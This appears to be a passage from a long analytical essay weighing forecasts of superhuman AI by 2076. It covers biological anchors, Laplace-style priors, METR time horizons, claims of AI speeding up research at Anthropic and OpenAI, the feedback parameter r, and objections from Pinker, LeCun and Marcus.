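Good expected machines to become far more intelligent than the best people. He argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, each machine would design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers points out that the gains could instead shrink with each generation. If a 10 per cent gain in intelligence allows only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, the total gain is about 21 per cent, however many generations follow. This possibility doesn't refute the fifty-year claim, which doesn't depend on runaway growth.

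The argument from brains gives no date without a further premise about the speed of progress. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries. He said in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, yet he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at over one half. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, accepted much the same reasoning in 1996 and predicted a singularity, the start of Good's intelligence explosion, by 2021.

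### The argument from computing power

Chalmers himself distrusted dates predicted from hardware trends. He thought the bottleneck was finding the right algorithms, and that nobody had come close. The argument from computing power depends on his being wrong, or at least on researchers finding adequate algorithms once they have enough computing power.

Much of the support for this bet comes from scaling laws, which are regularities in how models improve. Researchers train a series of models of increasing size and measure each one's error, which for a language model is how badly it predicts the next word. The error falls along a smooth curve, roughly

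*E* = *a* × *C*^(−*b*),

where *C* is the computation that goes into training, usually called compute, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers fit to the results. If *b* is 0.05, a value chosen here for illustration, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about 11 per cent. Sarma and colleagues count scaling laws among the few inputs to AI forecasts that carry a genuine predictive signal. But the curve is about guessing words. It doesn't show how small the error must be before a model can run a laboratory or win a lawsuit.

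Cotra (2020) tried to fill that gap in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. As Epoch AI explains, her method treats compute as the main bottleneck, which replaces a vague question about intelligence with one about a measurable quantity. The method has three steps.

Cotra based her estimates of the compute needed, which she called "anchors", on biology. One anchor is the computation a brain performs while a child grows up. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) calculates this as about 10^15 operations a second for thirty years, or roughly 10^9 seconds, which makes 10^24 operations. The highest anchor is all the computation in the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution, which Davidson puts at 10^41 operations, citing Cotra's estimate. Other anchors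 lie in between and depend on whether an AI must plan over seconds, weeks or years. Cotra weighted each anchor by how plausible she found it.

A projection of the supply of compute for training a model multiplies three growing factors: how much companies spend, how many operations each dollar buys, and how much algorithms get out of each operation. The product is called "effective compute".

The forecast date is the year when supply meets the requirement. Because the requirement is a spread of possibilities, the forecast is a spread of possible years.

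Cotra's range of dates centred on the 2050s. In 2022 she moved her own forecast to around 2040. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective that Scott Alexander published in February 2026, attributes most of the error to algorithms, which Cotra had assumed would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year. Later data showed a factor of about 3. Overall, she and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, those rates produce increases of about 600-fold and 140,000-fold. When the analyst John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's 2023 version of the model, the forecast date moved to 2030.

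Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on a paper about image recognition, which measured how quickly the compute needed to match a 2012 system had fallen. Later research found that algorithmic progress looks much slower on easy tasks like that one than at the frontier. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained at the time that an elaborate model depended on one or two rough guesses. He was right about algorithms, though he was mainly criticizing the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper.

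Yudkowsky objected to the anchors themselves. He didn't trust biology to show how much compute an artificial system would need, and he expected some new method to make the calculation irrelevant. The record partly supports him. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train in 2020, a third of what a brain performs in thirty years. Training runs soon passed the thirty-year total, but the resulting models fell far short of a capable adult. However, no new method has made the calculation irrelevant, and progress since 2020 has mostly followed the growth in compute, as Cotra assumed.

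Alexander notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. Keeping only the most plausible one, a brain that plans over hours or days, hardly changes the result, and he can't tell whether this was good design or luck. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the funding organisation where Cotra worked, defends the method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* as a way to set limits on the date. The AI Futures Project has since stopped using biological anchors. According to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its original model used METR's measurements of task length to set the compute required for an automated coder.

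A rough calculation shows that Karnofsky's defence suits a fifty-year window. The evolution anchor is 10^41 operations, about 3 × 10^17 times what GPT-3 needed. The calculation assumes that spending on a single training run rises from GPT-3's 4.6 million dollars to 100 billion and then stops rising, which supplies a factor of about 20,000. It also assumes that the price of compute falls a hundredfold every 16 years, in line with the projection that Davidson took from Cotra's draft. Effective compute then reaches the evolution anchor in about 2075 if algorithms improve only 1.3-fold a year, or in about 2042 if they improve threefold a year.

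So even a very demanding requirement might be met by 2076. But the slower date moves to about 2092 if the evolution anchor is 10^45, the figure Alexander gives. Both dates also assume that prices and algorithms will keep improving for decades, which limits on power, chips and data could prevent. And the anchor counts only the computation in animals' nervous systems. Rerunning evolution would also require simulating enough of their environment, including weather, predators and food, to test them.

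The weakest premise is still that enough compute will produce superhuman AI. It has held up better since 2020 than Chalmers would have expected, but the trend that has taken AI from writing clumsy prose to proving new theorems could stall before AI can do nearly everything the best people can.

### What to infer from seventy years without success

Davidson considers someone who has been cut off from the world since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Each year she learns only how much effort researchers have put in and that they haven't yet succeeded. He asks how likely she should think they are to succeed in the years ahead. By success he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost, which is close to superhuman AI.

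The mathematician Laplace devised a rule for questions like this. It treats each year as a trial with some fixed but unknown chance of success, and begins by regarding every possible chance as equally likely. After *n* failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). By 2026 there have been 70 failures, so the chance that the next fifty years all fail as well is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 120/121 = 71/121.

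That leaves 50/121, or about 41 per cent, for success by 2076.

The trouble with Laplace's rule is what it would have implied in 1956. It gives a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year of research and 91 per cent within the first ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. Davidson keeps the method but starts with a lower chance for the first year, 1/*N*. After *n* failures the chance for the next year becomes 1/(*N* + *n*), and the chance of success within the next *m* years is

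*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).

With *N* at 300, Davidson's central estimate, this gives 50/419, or about 12 per cent.

| Assumed chance in the first year | Chance of success between 2026 and 2076 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 50/121, about 41% |
| 1 in 50 | 50/169, about 30% |
| 1 in 100 | 50/219, about 23% |
| 1 in 300 | 50/419, about 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50/1,119, about 4% |

Davidson favours a starting chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and thinks anything above 1 in 50 would be hard to justify. The answer therefore depends mostly on his choice of number, which he based on comparisons between AI and other undertakings. If a serious scientific field has about a 25 per cent chance of reaching one of its central aims within a century, the starting chance is 1 in 300. A notable unsolved mathematical conjecture has roughly a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in a given year, which suggests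 a similar starting chance for AI, though proving a conjecture isn't much like building a mind. He calls all these comparisons fairly weak.

The formula does help with one common sceptical argument, that seventy years of broken promises show the goal is out of reach. Someone who expected the problem to take centuries, and so began at 1 in 300, should now be at 1 in 370, which is hardly any change. The failures are strong evidence only against expectations of quick success, which many of the field's founders held.

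Counting trials in years also ignores how much research is done each year. Davidson instead counts each 1 per cent increase in all the research done so far as a trial. He assumed that research typically grows by 4.3 per cent a year and AI research by 11 per cent, so one year of AI research contains as many trials as about two and a half typical years. On that basis, the past seventy years count as 174 typical years and the next fifty as 124, and the chance by 2076 rises from 12 to about 21 per cent. But growth of 11 per cent a year for fifty years would multiply the number of researchers by about 185, so 21 per cent is on the high side.

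Counting growth in compute raises the chance further. Davidson's central estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 were 4 per cent when he counted years, 8 per cent when he counted research and 15 per cent when he counted compute. The last figure is so high partly because he gave weight to starting the count much later than 1956. After combining the approaches and allowing a 10 per cent chance that AGI is impossible, he arrived at 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100.

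A reader who commented on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explainer of Davidson's method, called the method useless because AI research never had a clear-cut first trial. Davidson accepts that the trials are a simplification. He tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades these models' results were within a factor of two of his own model's. This answers the objection reasonably well, but it doesn't help justify the choice of starting chance.

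A bigger limitation, which Davidson acknowledges, is that the woman cut off since 1956 knows nothing about what AI can do. She would make the same forecast whether the best program of 2026 could prove new theorems or could barely play draughts. People who know more should adjust her number. To raise a forecast of 12 per cent above 50 per cent, the progress so far would have to be about seven times as likely if AGI arrives by 2076 as if it doesn't. Starting from 21 per cent, a factor of about four is enough. That factor seems modest given the very wide range of things current models can do. A sceptic can reply that impressive programs have raised false hopes before, and so are common whether or not AGI arrives by 2076, but the programs that misled Simon and Minsky did only a few narrow things.

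### The argument from money

The last argument is that superhuman AI would be immensely valuable to whoever had it, so companies and governments will keep funding efforts to build it. On this view, those efforts will probably succeed within decades, because well-funded attempts at feasible goals tend to.

The claim about well-funded attempts is the weakest part. Davidson lists 11 ambitious research efforts that succeeded, with a median time of 75 years. Because he chose only successes, the list is less encouraging for AI, a 70-year-old field, than it seems. It leaves out efforts that were still unfinished after 75 years. Governments have funded fusion research since the 1950s, for example, and no fusion plant yet sells electricity.

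Continued funding isn't guaranteed either. Davidson thought a 100-billion-dollar training run plausible only if earlier, cheaper runs had shown promising returns, so funding could stop after a few disappointing years. But over fifty years, even a complete halt to research for a decade would lower the 12 per cent from the year-by-year calculation only to about 10.

Sarma and colleagues regard heavy investment as evidence in its own right, because it reflects informed bets by people who stand to lose money. But investors can do very well from software that handles customer complaints and never comes near superhuman ability, so money spent on data centres is mostly a bet that AI will be useful.

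Yudkowsky drew a better argument from the same incentives. He reasoned that if the current method were going to take until the 2050s, people would work hard to find a quicker one, so a forecast based on a single method will tend to be too late. This argument carries weight over fifty years. It is also a reason not to count investment twice, since much of the money pays for researchers and compute, and the 21 per cent figure is already based on the assumption that research effort will keep growing rapidly.

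## What do recent measurements show, and is AI speeding up its own development?

How much AI's recent progress should raise Davidson's estimate of 12 to 21 per cent for 2076 depends on how one measures it. Forecasters most often use METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

### How METR computes a time horizon

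Most benchmarks are little use for tracking long-term progress because models soon get nearly everything on a new test right, and their scores on its harder replacement aren't comparable with the old ones. METR avoids this problem by placing all its tasks on one scale, the time each takes a skilled person. Its first set ranged from 66 single-step software tasks, which take between one and 30 seconds, to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*.

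METR runs a model on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to its successes and failures. Slightly simplified, the curve is

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *P* is the model's chance of success at a task that takes a person time *t*, and *k* describes how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is shorter. If *k* is 1, it is a quarter of *h*. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in spring 2026, roughly fits this pattern, with a 50 per cent horizon of about 16 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of about four.

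A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the task would take a person. The AI itself may finish in minutes.

The human times are less certain than the curve makes them look. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. METR also can't tell where a model's limit is unless the model fails some tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the model that led Cotra to revise her forecast, was so uncertain because the model solved some of the hardest tasks. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

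METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, so it grows tenfold in a year. Between 2019 and 2025 it doubled roughly every seven months, or a little over threefold a year.

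After METR's January figures, a forum post called *METR Time Horizons* offered an explanation for the faster pace. Companies were putting much more computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and learns from whether it succeeds. On this account, growth will slow once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of compute spending, because that share can't keep multiplying. The post predicted that this would happen in 2026 or 2027, so the November figure is weak evidence against the prediction, though there is still time for it to come true.

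### Weaker results on judgement

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as it can for code and much of mathematics. It is harder to apply to a decision such as which research direction to pursue, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good. The November update therefore also included tasks that require judgement.

In one of them, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Press accounts of these ratings differ, so "none" may be too strong. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

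These results support Witkin's older argument, in *Against the METR graph*, that METR's tasks are unlike real work. He quotes METR's own list of the differences: a computer scores every task, none involves working with or against other autonomous agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource. He also objects that METR timed a small, biased sample of people.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is a low bar and that the chart covers only software. He concedes that METR's 80 per cent chart has the same general shape, so the first objection lowers the curve without changing its direction much. The second is more serious for forecasts of superhuman AI, because a horizon of a week in software would not show that an AI could negotiate a treaty or choose which disease to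 study.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is broader because it combines the results of many benchmarks. It estimates both how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so models that took different tests can share a scale. The units are arbitrary, but growth in the scores over time is meaningful. The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

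Naam's rule of thumb is that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 per cent horizon. By that rule, fourteen points a year means one doubling roughly every 4.3 months. The score on OpenAI's own version of the index, which also uses tests the company developed, has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is one doubling every 3.7 months, very close to METR's figure. But the rule comes from models that METR had already measured, so the two methods aren't independent. The index also shares a weakness of the benchmarks it combines, which consist mostly of questions that people can mark.

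### Navier–Stokes and Riemann

The most startling claims of 2026 were in mathematics. In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for the flow of liquids and gases always have smooth solutions or whether those solutions can break down. The problem has been open for roughly nine decades, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for an answer.

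The claim comes from OpenAI, and the Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reports it without citing an independent check. The Clay Institute awards a prize only after a solution has appeared in a suitable publication and mathematicians have generally accepted it for at least two years, so the institute can't confirm this solution before the autumn of 2028.

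OpenAI's October release claims only a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis states where all the important zeros lie for a particular function that mathematicians use to study prime numbers. The Next Web reported that month that OpenAI had published 722 manuscripts by the model behind the Navier–Stokes claim, including one about a region that contains no zeros. If correct, that result would narrow down where the zeros can be without proving the hypothesis. Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and OpenAI warned that results without such a proof could contain errors.

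If the Navier–Stokes proof holds up, an AI will have outperformed every mathematician who worked on the problem. That would be superhuman performance at one task, in a subject where checking an answer is far easier than finding it. In METR's judgement tasks, checking is not far easier than finding, so the proof would not contradict the poor marks for test design.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

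These trends in what models can do could steepen if AI has begun to do a substantial part of AI research. METR went to Anthropic to find out whether this was happening. Its researchers saw scores for unreleased models, records of computing use and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 key staff.

The main evidence in the public version is Anthropic's own adaptation of the Epoch index. By this measure, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement is less precise, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

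With Anthropic's internal models included, the chart shows a speed-up that is hard to see from outside. As thezvi concedes, someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Three of the internal models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and outsiders can't test them yet. When Anthropic releases them or their successors, other groups will be able to check at least this part of the finding.

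METR attributes most of the acceleration by October 2026 to Anthropic's use of AI, though it thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly helps people do research and does little of it independently. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, which is a good reason not to rely on that finding.

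The attribution to AI is also the hardest part for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence for it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but thinks publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster.

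McCandlish's reason is sensible, but it doesn't make the public evidence any stronger. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader with full access might not be sure. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics also question how well METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

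Some of the evidence that did get out is hard to interpret. Staff who used the most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If they are right, most of the extra productivity is not speeding up the models' improvement, which is only about twice as fast. The staff may be waiting for experiments to run, or they may overestimate how much AI helps them.

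Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. This doesn't necessarily mean they did much more research. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, she can do at most twice as much research. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, used standard economic models and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. He assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

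### Was it the money?

According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of Anthropic's acceleration, and they leave open how much came from AI. This doesn't flatly contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute as a cause. A company can also buy more computing power for experiments, more data and more researchers.

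The two explanations also overlap, because much of the new money buys AI labour. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) used about $2,400 worth of computing a day at list prices, up from $1,500 in September. That computing is spending, but METR would also count it as use of AI. Separating the two explanations would require estimating how fast Anthropic would have progressed if it had spent the same amount but none of it on AI agents.

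Naam thinks that much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public record came from catching up with its rivals. OpenAI's figures give his view some support. OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on agents, yet the company's index has been rising only about 17 per cent faster than Epoch AI's (16.4 points a year against 14). The comparison is loose because the two indices use different tests. But if heavy use of AI were enough to double a company's rate of progress, OpenAI would probably be outpacing the general trend by more. METR's finding is good evidence that Anthropic sped up, but much weaker evidence about why.

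### Hours of work, or minutes?

OpenAI has published more detail than Anthropic about how AI performs inside the company. For its first report, in September, OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether agents had succeeded at real tasks from its researchers and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that the success rate of agents working without help rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours.

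The results vary widely by task. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35 per cent at launching them, and 25 per cent at writing the code that serves finished models to users. OpenAI's staff also said that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). But one researcher credited an agent with suggesting important ideas.

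Naam draws a much gloomier conclusion from the same data. He estimates that agents can succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he adjusts the figure upwards for ambiguous or impossible requests, and up to about nine minutes at Google, which has published a similar chart. Estimates that convert Epoch AI's index into METR's units are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one.

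METR's curve helps explain how agents can complete nearly half of tasks lasting several hours and still be unreliable on tasks longer than 16 minutes. The lower half of the table shows the curve fitted to OpenAI's two published success rates for each month, assuming typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups of tasks.

| OpenAI's agents, working alone | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
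| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon, from the fitted curve | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon, from the fitted curve | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this rough calculation, the 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's pace. The 80 per cent horizon hardly grew, and would take about 19 months to double at that rate. Agents got much better at long tasks without getting much more reliable at short ones. This would explain why OpenAI reports rapid progress while Naam finds that its 80 per cent horizon is growing far more slowly than the forecasts imply.

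The 80 per cent figures are uncertain because they come from drawing a curve through only two points and extending it to tasks much shorter than either. Their match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since he made adjustments that this calculation leaves out. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed the tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they now delegate harder tasks, the success rate could stay flat even though the models have improved.

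Naam himself notes that METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and that an expert who already knows the project might be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's estimates are for work in its own research organisation, so some of the 33-fold gap may come from differences in who is doing the work. If the full tenfold difference applies, the gap shrinks to about threefold.

Agents can also be very useful without being reliable on their own. In OpenAI's September report, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. A program that needs one correction in an afternoon still saves most of the afternoon. OpenAI also asked 101 staff what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40 per cent of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its compute. These trades were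 hypothetical, but they suggest that staff find the agents useful for more than 16 minutes of work.

Naam's case against the fastest forecasts is still strong for companies that want AI to do research without supervision, because that work requires reliability. If the real 80 per cent horizon is 16 minutes, claims that AI can already manage weeks of independent research are far from true.

### When research by AI feeds on itself

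A faster pace today doesn't show that the pace will keep increasing. That depends on whether AI's ability to find ideas improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Economists often reduce this question to a single number, *r*.

Software efficiency is the amount of useful AI work that a company gets from a given quantity of computing power. Suppose that each time the total amount of research done so far doubles, software efficiency doubles *r* times. Suppose also that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the company does research twice as fast. But the next doubling requires more research than the last one did, by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). The time it takes is therefore the previous time multiplied by

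2^(1/*r*) / 2.

If *r* is 1, the extra researchers exactly offset the extra difficulty, and every doubling takes the same amount of time. If *r* is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, which is the intelligence explosion that Good described. If it is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and the feedback fades. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

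| *r* | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16 | 22 | 29 |

Estimates of *r* vary widely between fields. The 2020 study that Fisher and Severini cite found that research productivity in the economy as a whole halves about every 13 years, so the amount of research has to double in that time to keep growth steady. If efficiency grows by 1.5 per cent a year, it completes about 0.28 of a doubling in 13 years, which makes *r* about 0.28. For computer chips, according to the same study, research effort grew about 18-fold between the early 1970s and the 2010s, or slightly more than four doublings, while the number of components on a chip doubled more than twenty times. That puts *r* at about 5.

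AI software probably lies somewhere between the two. In later work, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. That range includes both a feedback loop that fades and one that accelerates sharply. The middle value gives only a gentle acceleration, with the fourth doubling taking 8.5 months instead of 12. The evidence doesn't settle whether the true value is above or below 1.

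METR's figure of 1.9 doesn't settle the matter, because people still direct the research at Anthropic and the company's computing power keeps growing. The figure reflects how fast capabilities are advancing with AI's help and a great deal of money. Estimating *r* from it would require knowing how much total research effort rose, and much of the evidence for that is confidential.

Even if AI did all the research, its experiments would still need computing power. If a laboratory doubled its number of AI researchers without adding chips, they might have to wait to run experiments, and its research effort would then less than double.

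A METR experiment gives some idea of how far AI was from developing itself without human help around the middle of 2026. METR gave six models up to 10,000 dollars each to find improvements in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The best two models sped up the training by about 1 and 1.5 per cent, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. People had spent roughly 2,500 dollars on each 1 per cent improvement, though METR stresses that this figure is very uncertain.

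The better agents were the cheaper option on small budgets, but above about $3,300, people got more for the money than even the best agent did. Newer models may do better, but the pattern matters because the feedback loop requires AI to keep finding improvements after it has used up the easy ones.

### From 16 minutes to a year of work

Even if *r* is below 1 and the loop fades, people can still advance AI by hiring more researchers and building more chips, as they did for all the progress up to 2024.

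From Naam's pessimistic starting point, an 80 per cent horizon of 16 minutes, reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would require a 7,500-fold increase, or about 13 doublings. At METR's 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about four years. At one year per doubling, it would take 13 years. Even at 19 months, the slow rate that the fitted curve suggests for OpenAI's agents, it would take about twenty years, which is still before 2050.

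So the trend's starting level matters little over fifty years. Naam's 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which is 18 months at METR's pace and five years at one doubling a year. A delay of that size would make a forecast of superhuman AI in 2027 wrong but hardly affect one for 2076. Whether the doublings continue matters far more, since a trend that stopped after eight would leave AI at about 68 hours, less than two weeks of work.

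Task length may be a poor measure of progress towards superhuman AI. An AI that could reliably do a year of programming would match a skilled programmer, but superhuman AI has to outperform the best people in nearly every intellectual field. Long tasks also require different abilities from short ones. Someone with 16 minutes of work to do usually knows what it is, but someone with a year of work has to keep deciding what is worth doing and notice when a plan has failed. METR's judgement tasks come closer to testing these abilities, and the models did worst on them. Steady improvement on those tasks would be better evidence for superhuman AI by 2076 than several more doublings in the length of software tasks that a computer can mark.

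## What could stop superhuman AI from arriving within fifty years?

Sceptics give several reasons to think that progress will slow or stop before AI's judgement is as good as its theorem proving. Most of these obstacles would delay superhuman AI, but few would delay it until 2076.

### Can anyone extrapolate intelligence?

Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* disputes forecasts that treat intelligence as a quantity and extend a line on a chart to predict it. One example is from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to a primary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a clever secondary-school student, and extended the line to reach AGI by 2027. School years work as a scale for children because children go through roughly the same changes in the same order. Language models don't develop this way, so we can't infer what a model will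 learn to do next from knowing that it is at "secondary-school level".

In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) objected to a similar line running from animals through dull and clever people to superintelligence. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. He also cited a 2017 joke paper that "proves" no machine can ever be larger than a person, because size isn't a single quantity either. A snake is long but thin, for example, but a cruise ship is still bigger than a person.

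The joke works because a cruise ship is bigger in every direction, so nobody has to combine length, height and weight into one number. AI doesn't yet surpass people at every skill. In *AI #196*, a late-November post, thezvi celebrated an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis and also called AIs "remarkably bad" at writing. Alexander accepts that AI's abilities are uneven, but expects continued improvement to carry it past people even where it is weakest. That follows only if the weak abilities keep improving too. He cites a common factor behind benchmark scores, which suggests that they will. But the scores may correlate partly because companies that can afford bigger models also spend more on training every skill.

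Robbins (2026) asks of the feared machine, "Smarter at what?" in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire on the exchange. The definition of superhuman AI answers that question, and anyone can check whether a system meets it one task at a time, without measuring overall intelligence. Pinker's argument therefore counts against dates that forecasters extrapolate from a single trend line, such as Aschenbrenner's 2027. To use it against arrival by 2076, a sceptic would have to name a good number of abilities that won't improve enough by then.

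Past attempts to name obstacles to AI progress went badly. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that in 2022 Pinker, Marcus and others were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. For example, GPT-3 couldn't count the trophies on a table after someone put down two and added another, which GPT-4 could do easily. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that AIs couldn't work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. He now concedes that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report by IT之家.

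In November, Pinker (2026) discussed the ending of *AI 2027* in which AI exterminates humanity, and noted in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that the year *AI 2027* had presented as most likely was only about six weeks away. This is a fair reason to doubt the scenario, but it hardly affects a forecast for 2076.

### World models, abstraction and learning on the job

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, thinks that language models lack a world model, an internal simulation that lets a system predict the effects of its actions. In 2022 he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly answering that the object moves.

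LeCun's example failed, but his argument could still be right, because a system can describe what happens to a glass on a moving table and still be unable to steer a robot that carries one. LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which in 2026 is trying to build systems that learn how the world behaves from video and other sensory data.

Marcus's complaint is that language models don't form reliable abstractions, so they fail when a problem departs too far from their training data. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet that, by 2029, AI would still be unable to do most of five things:

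- explain what is happening in a film
- answer questions reliably about a novel
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description
- translate published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

AI now looks close to doing the last of these. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Williams reports that others have independently verified it, although a day later Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* still called it unverified. According to thezvi, Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Translating arbitrary published proofs is a somewhat different task, but it takes much of the same skill. AI that can cook in an unfamiliar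 kitchen is probably a long way off, but superhuman AI doesn't require that ability.

Sceptics also cited ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 5 per cent of them in 2024, and its o3 model reached 87.5 per cent by that December, using a great deal of computing power. The designers released a harder version in March 2025. The leading models scored in the low single digits on it at first but passed 50 per cent before the end of the year.

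The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, a guest on Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), holds that AI doesn't reason as people do and that researchers need better ways to measure it. In 2025 her group found that models that solved test puzzles often used superficial shortcuts instead of the intended rule. High scores on such puzzles therefore may not carry over to unfamiliar problems. But a system whose shortcuts worked on nearly all intellectual tasks would still qualify as superhuman.

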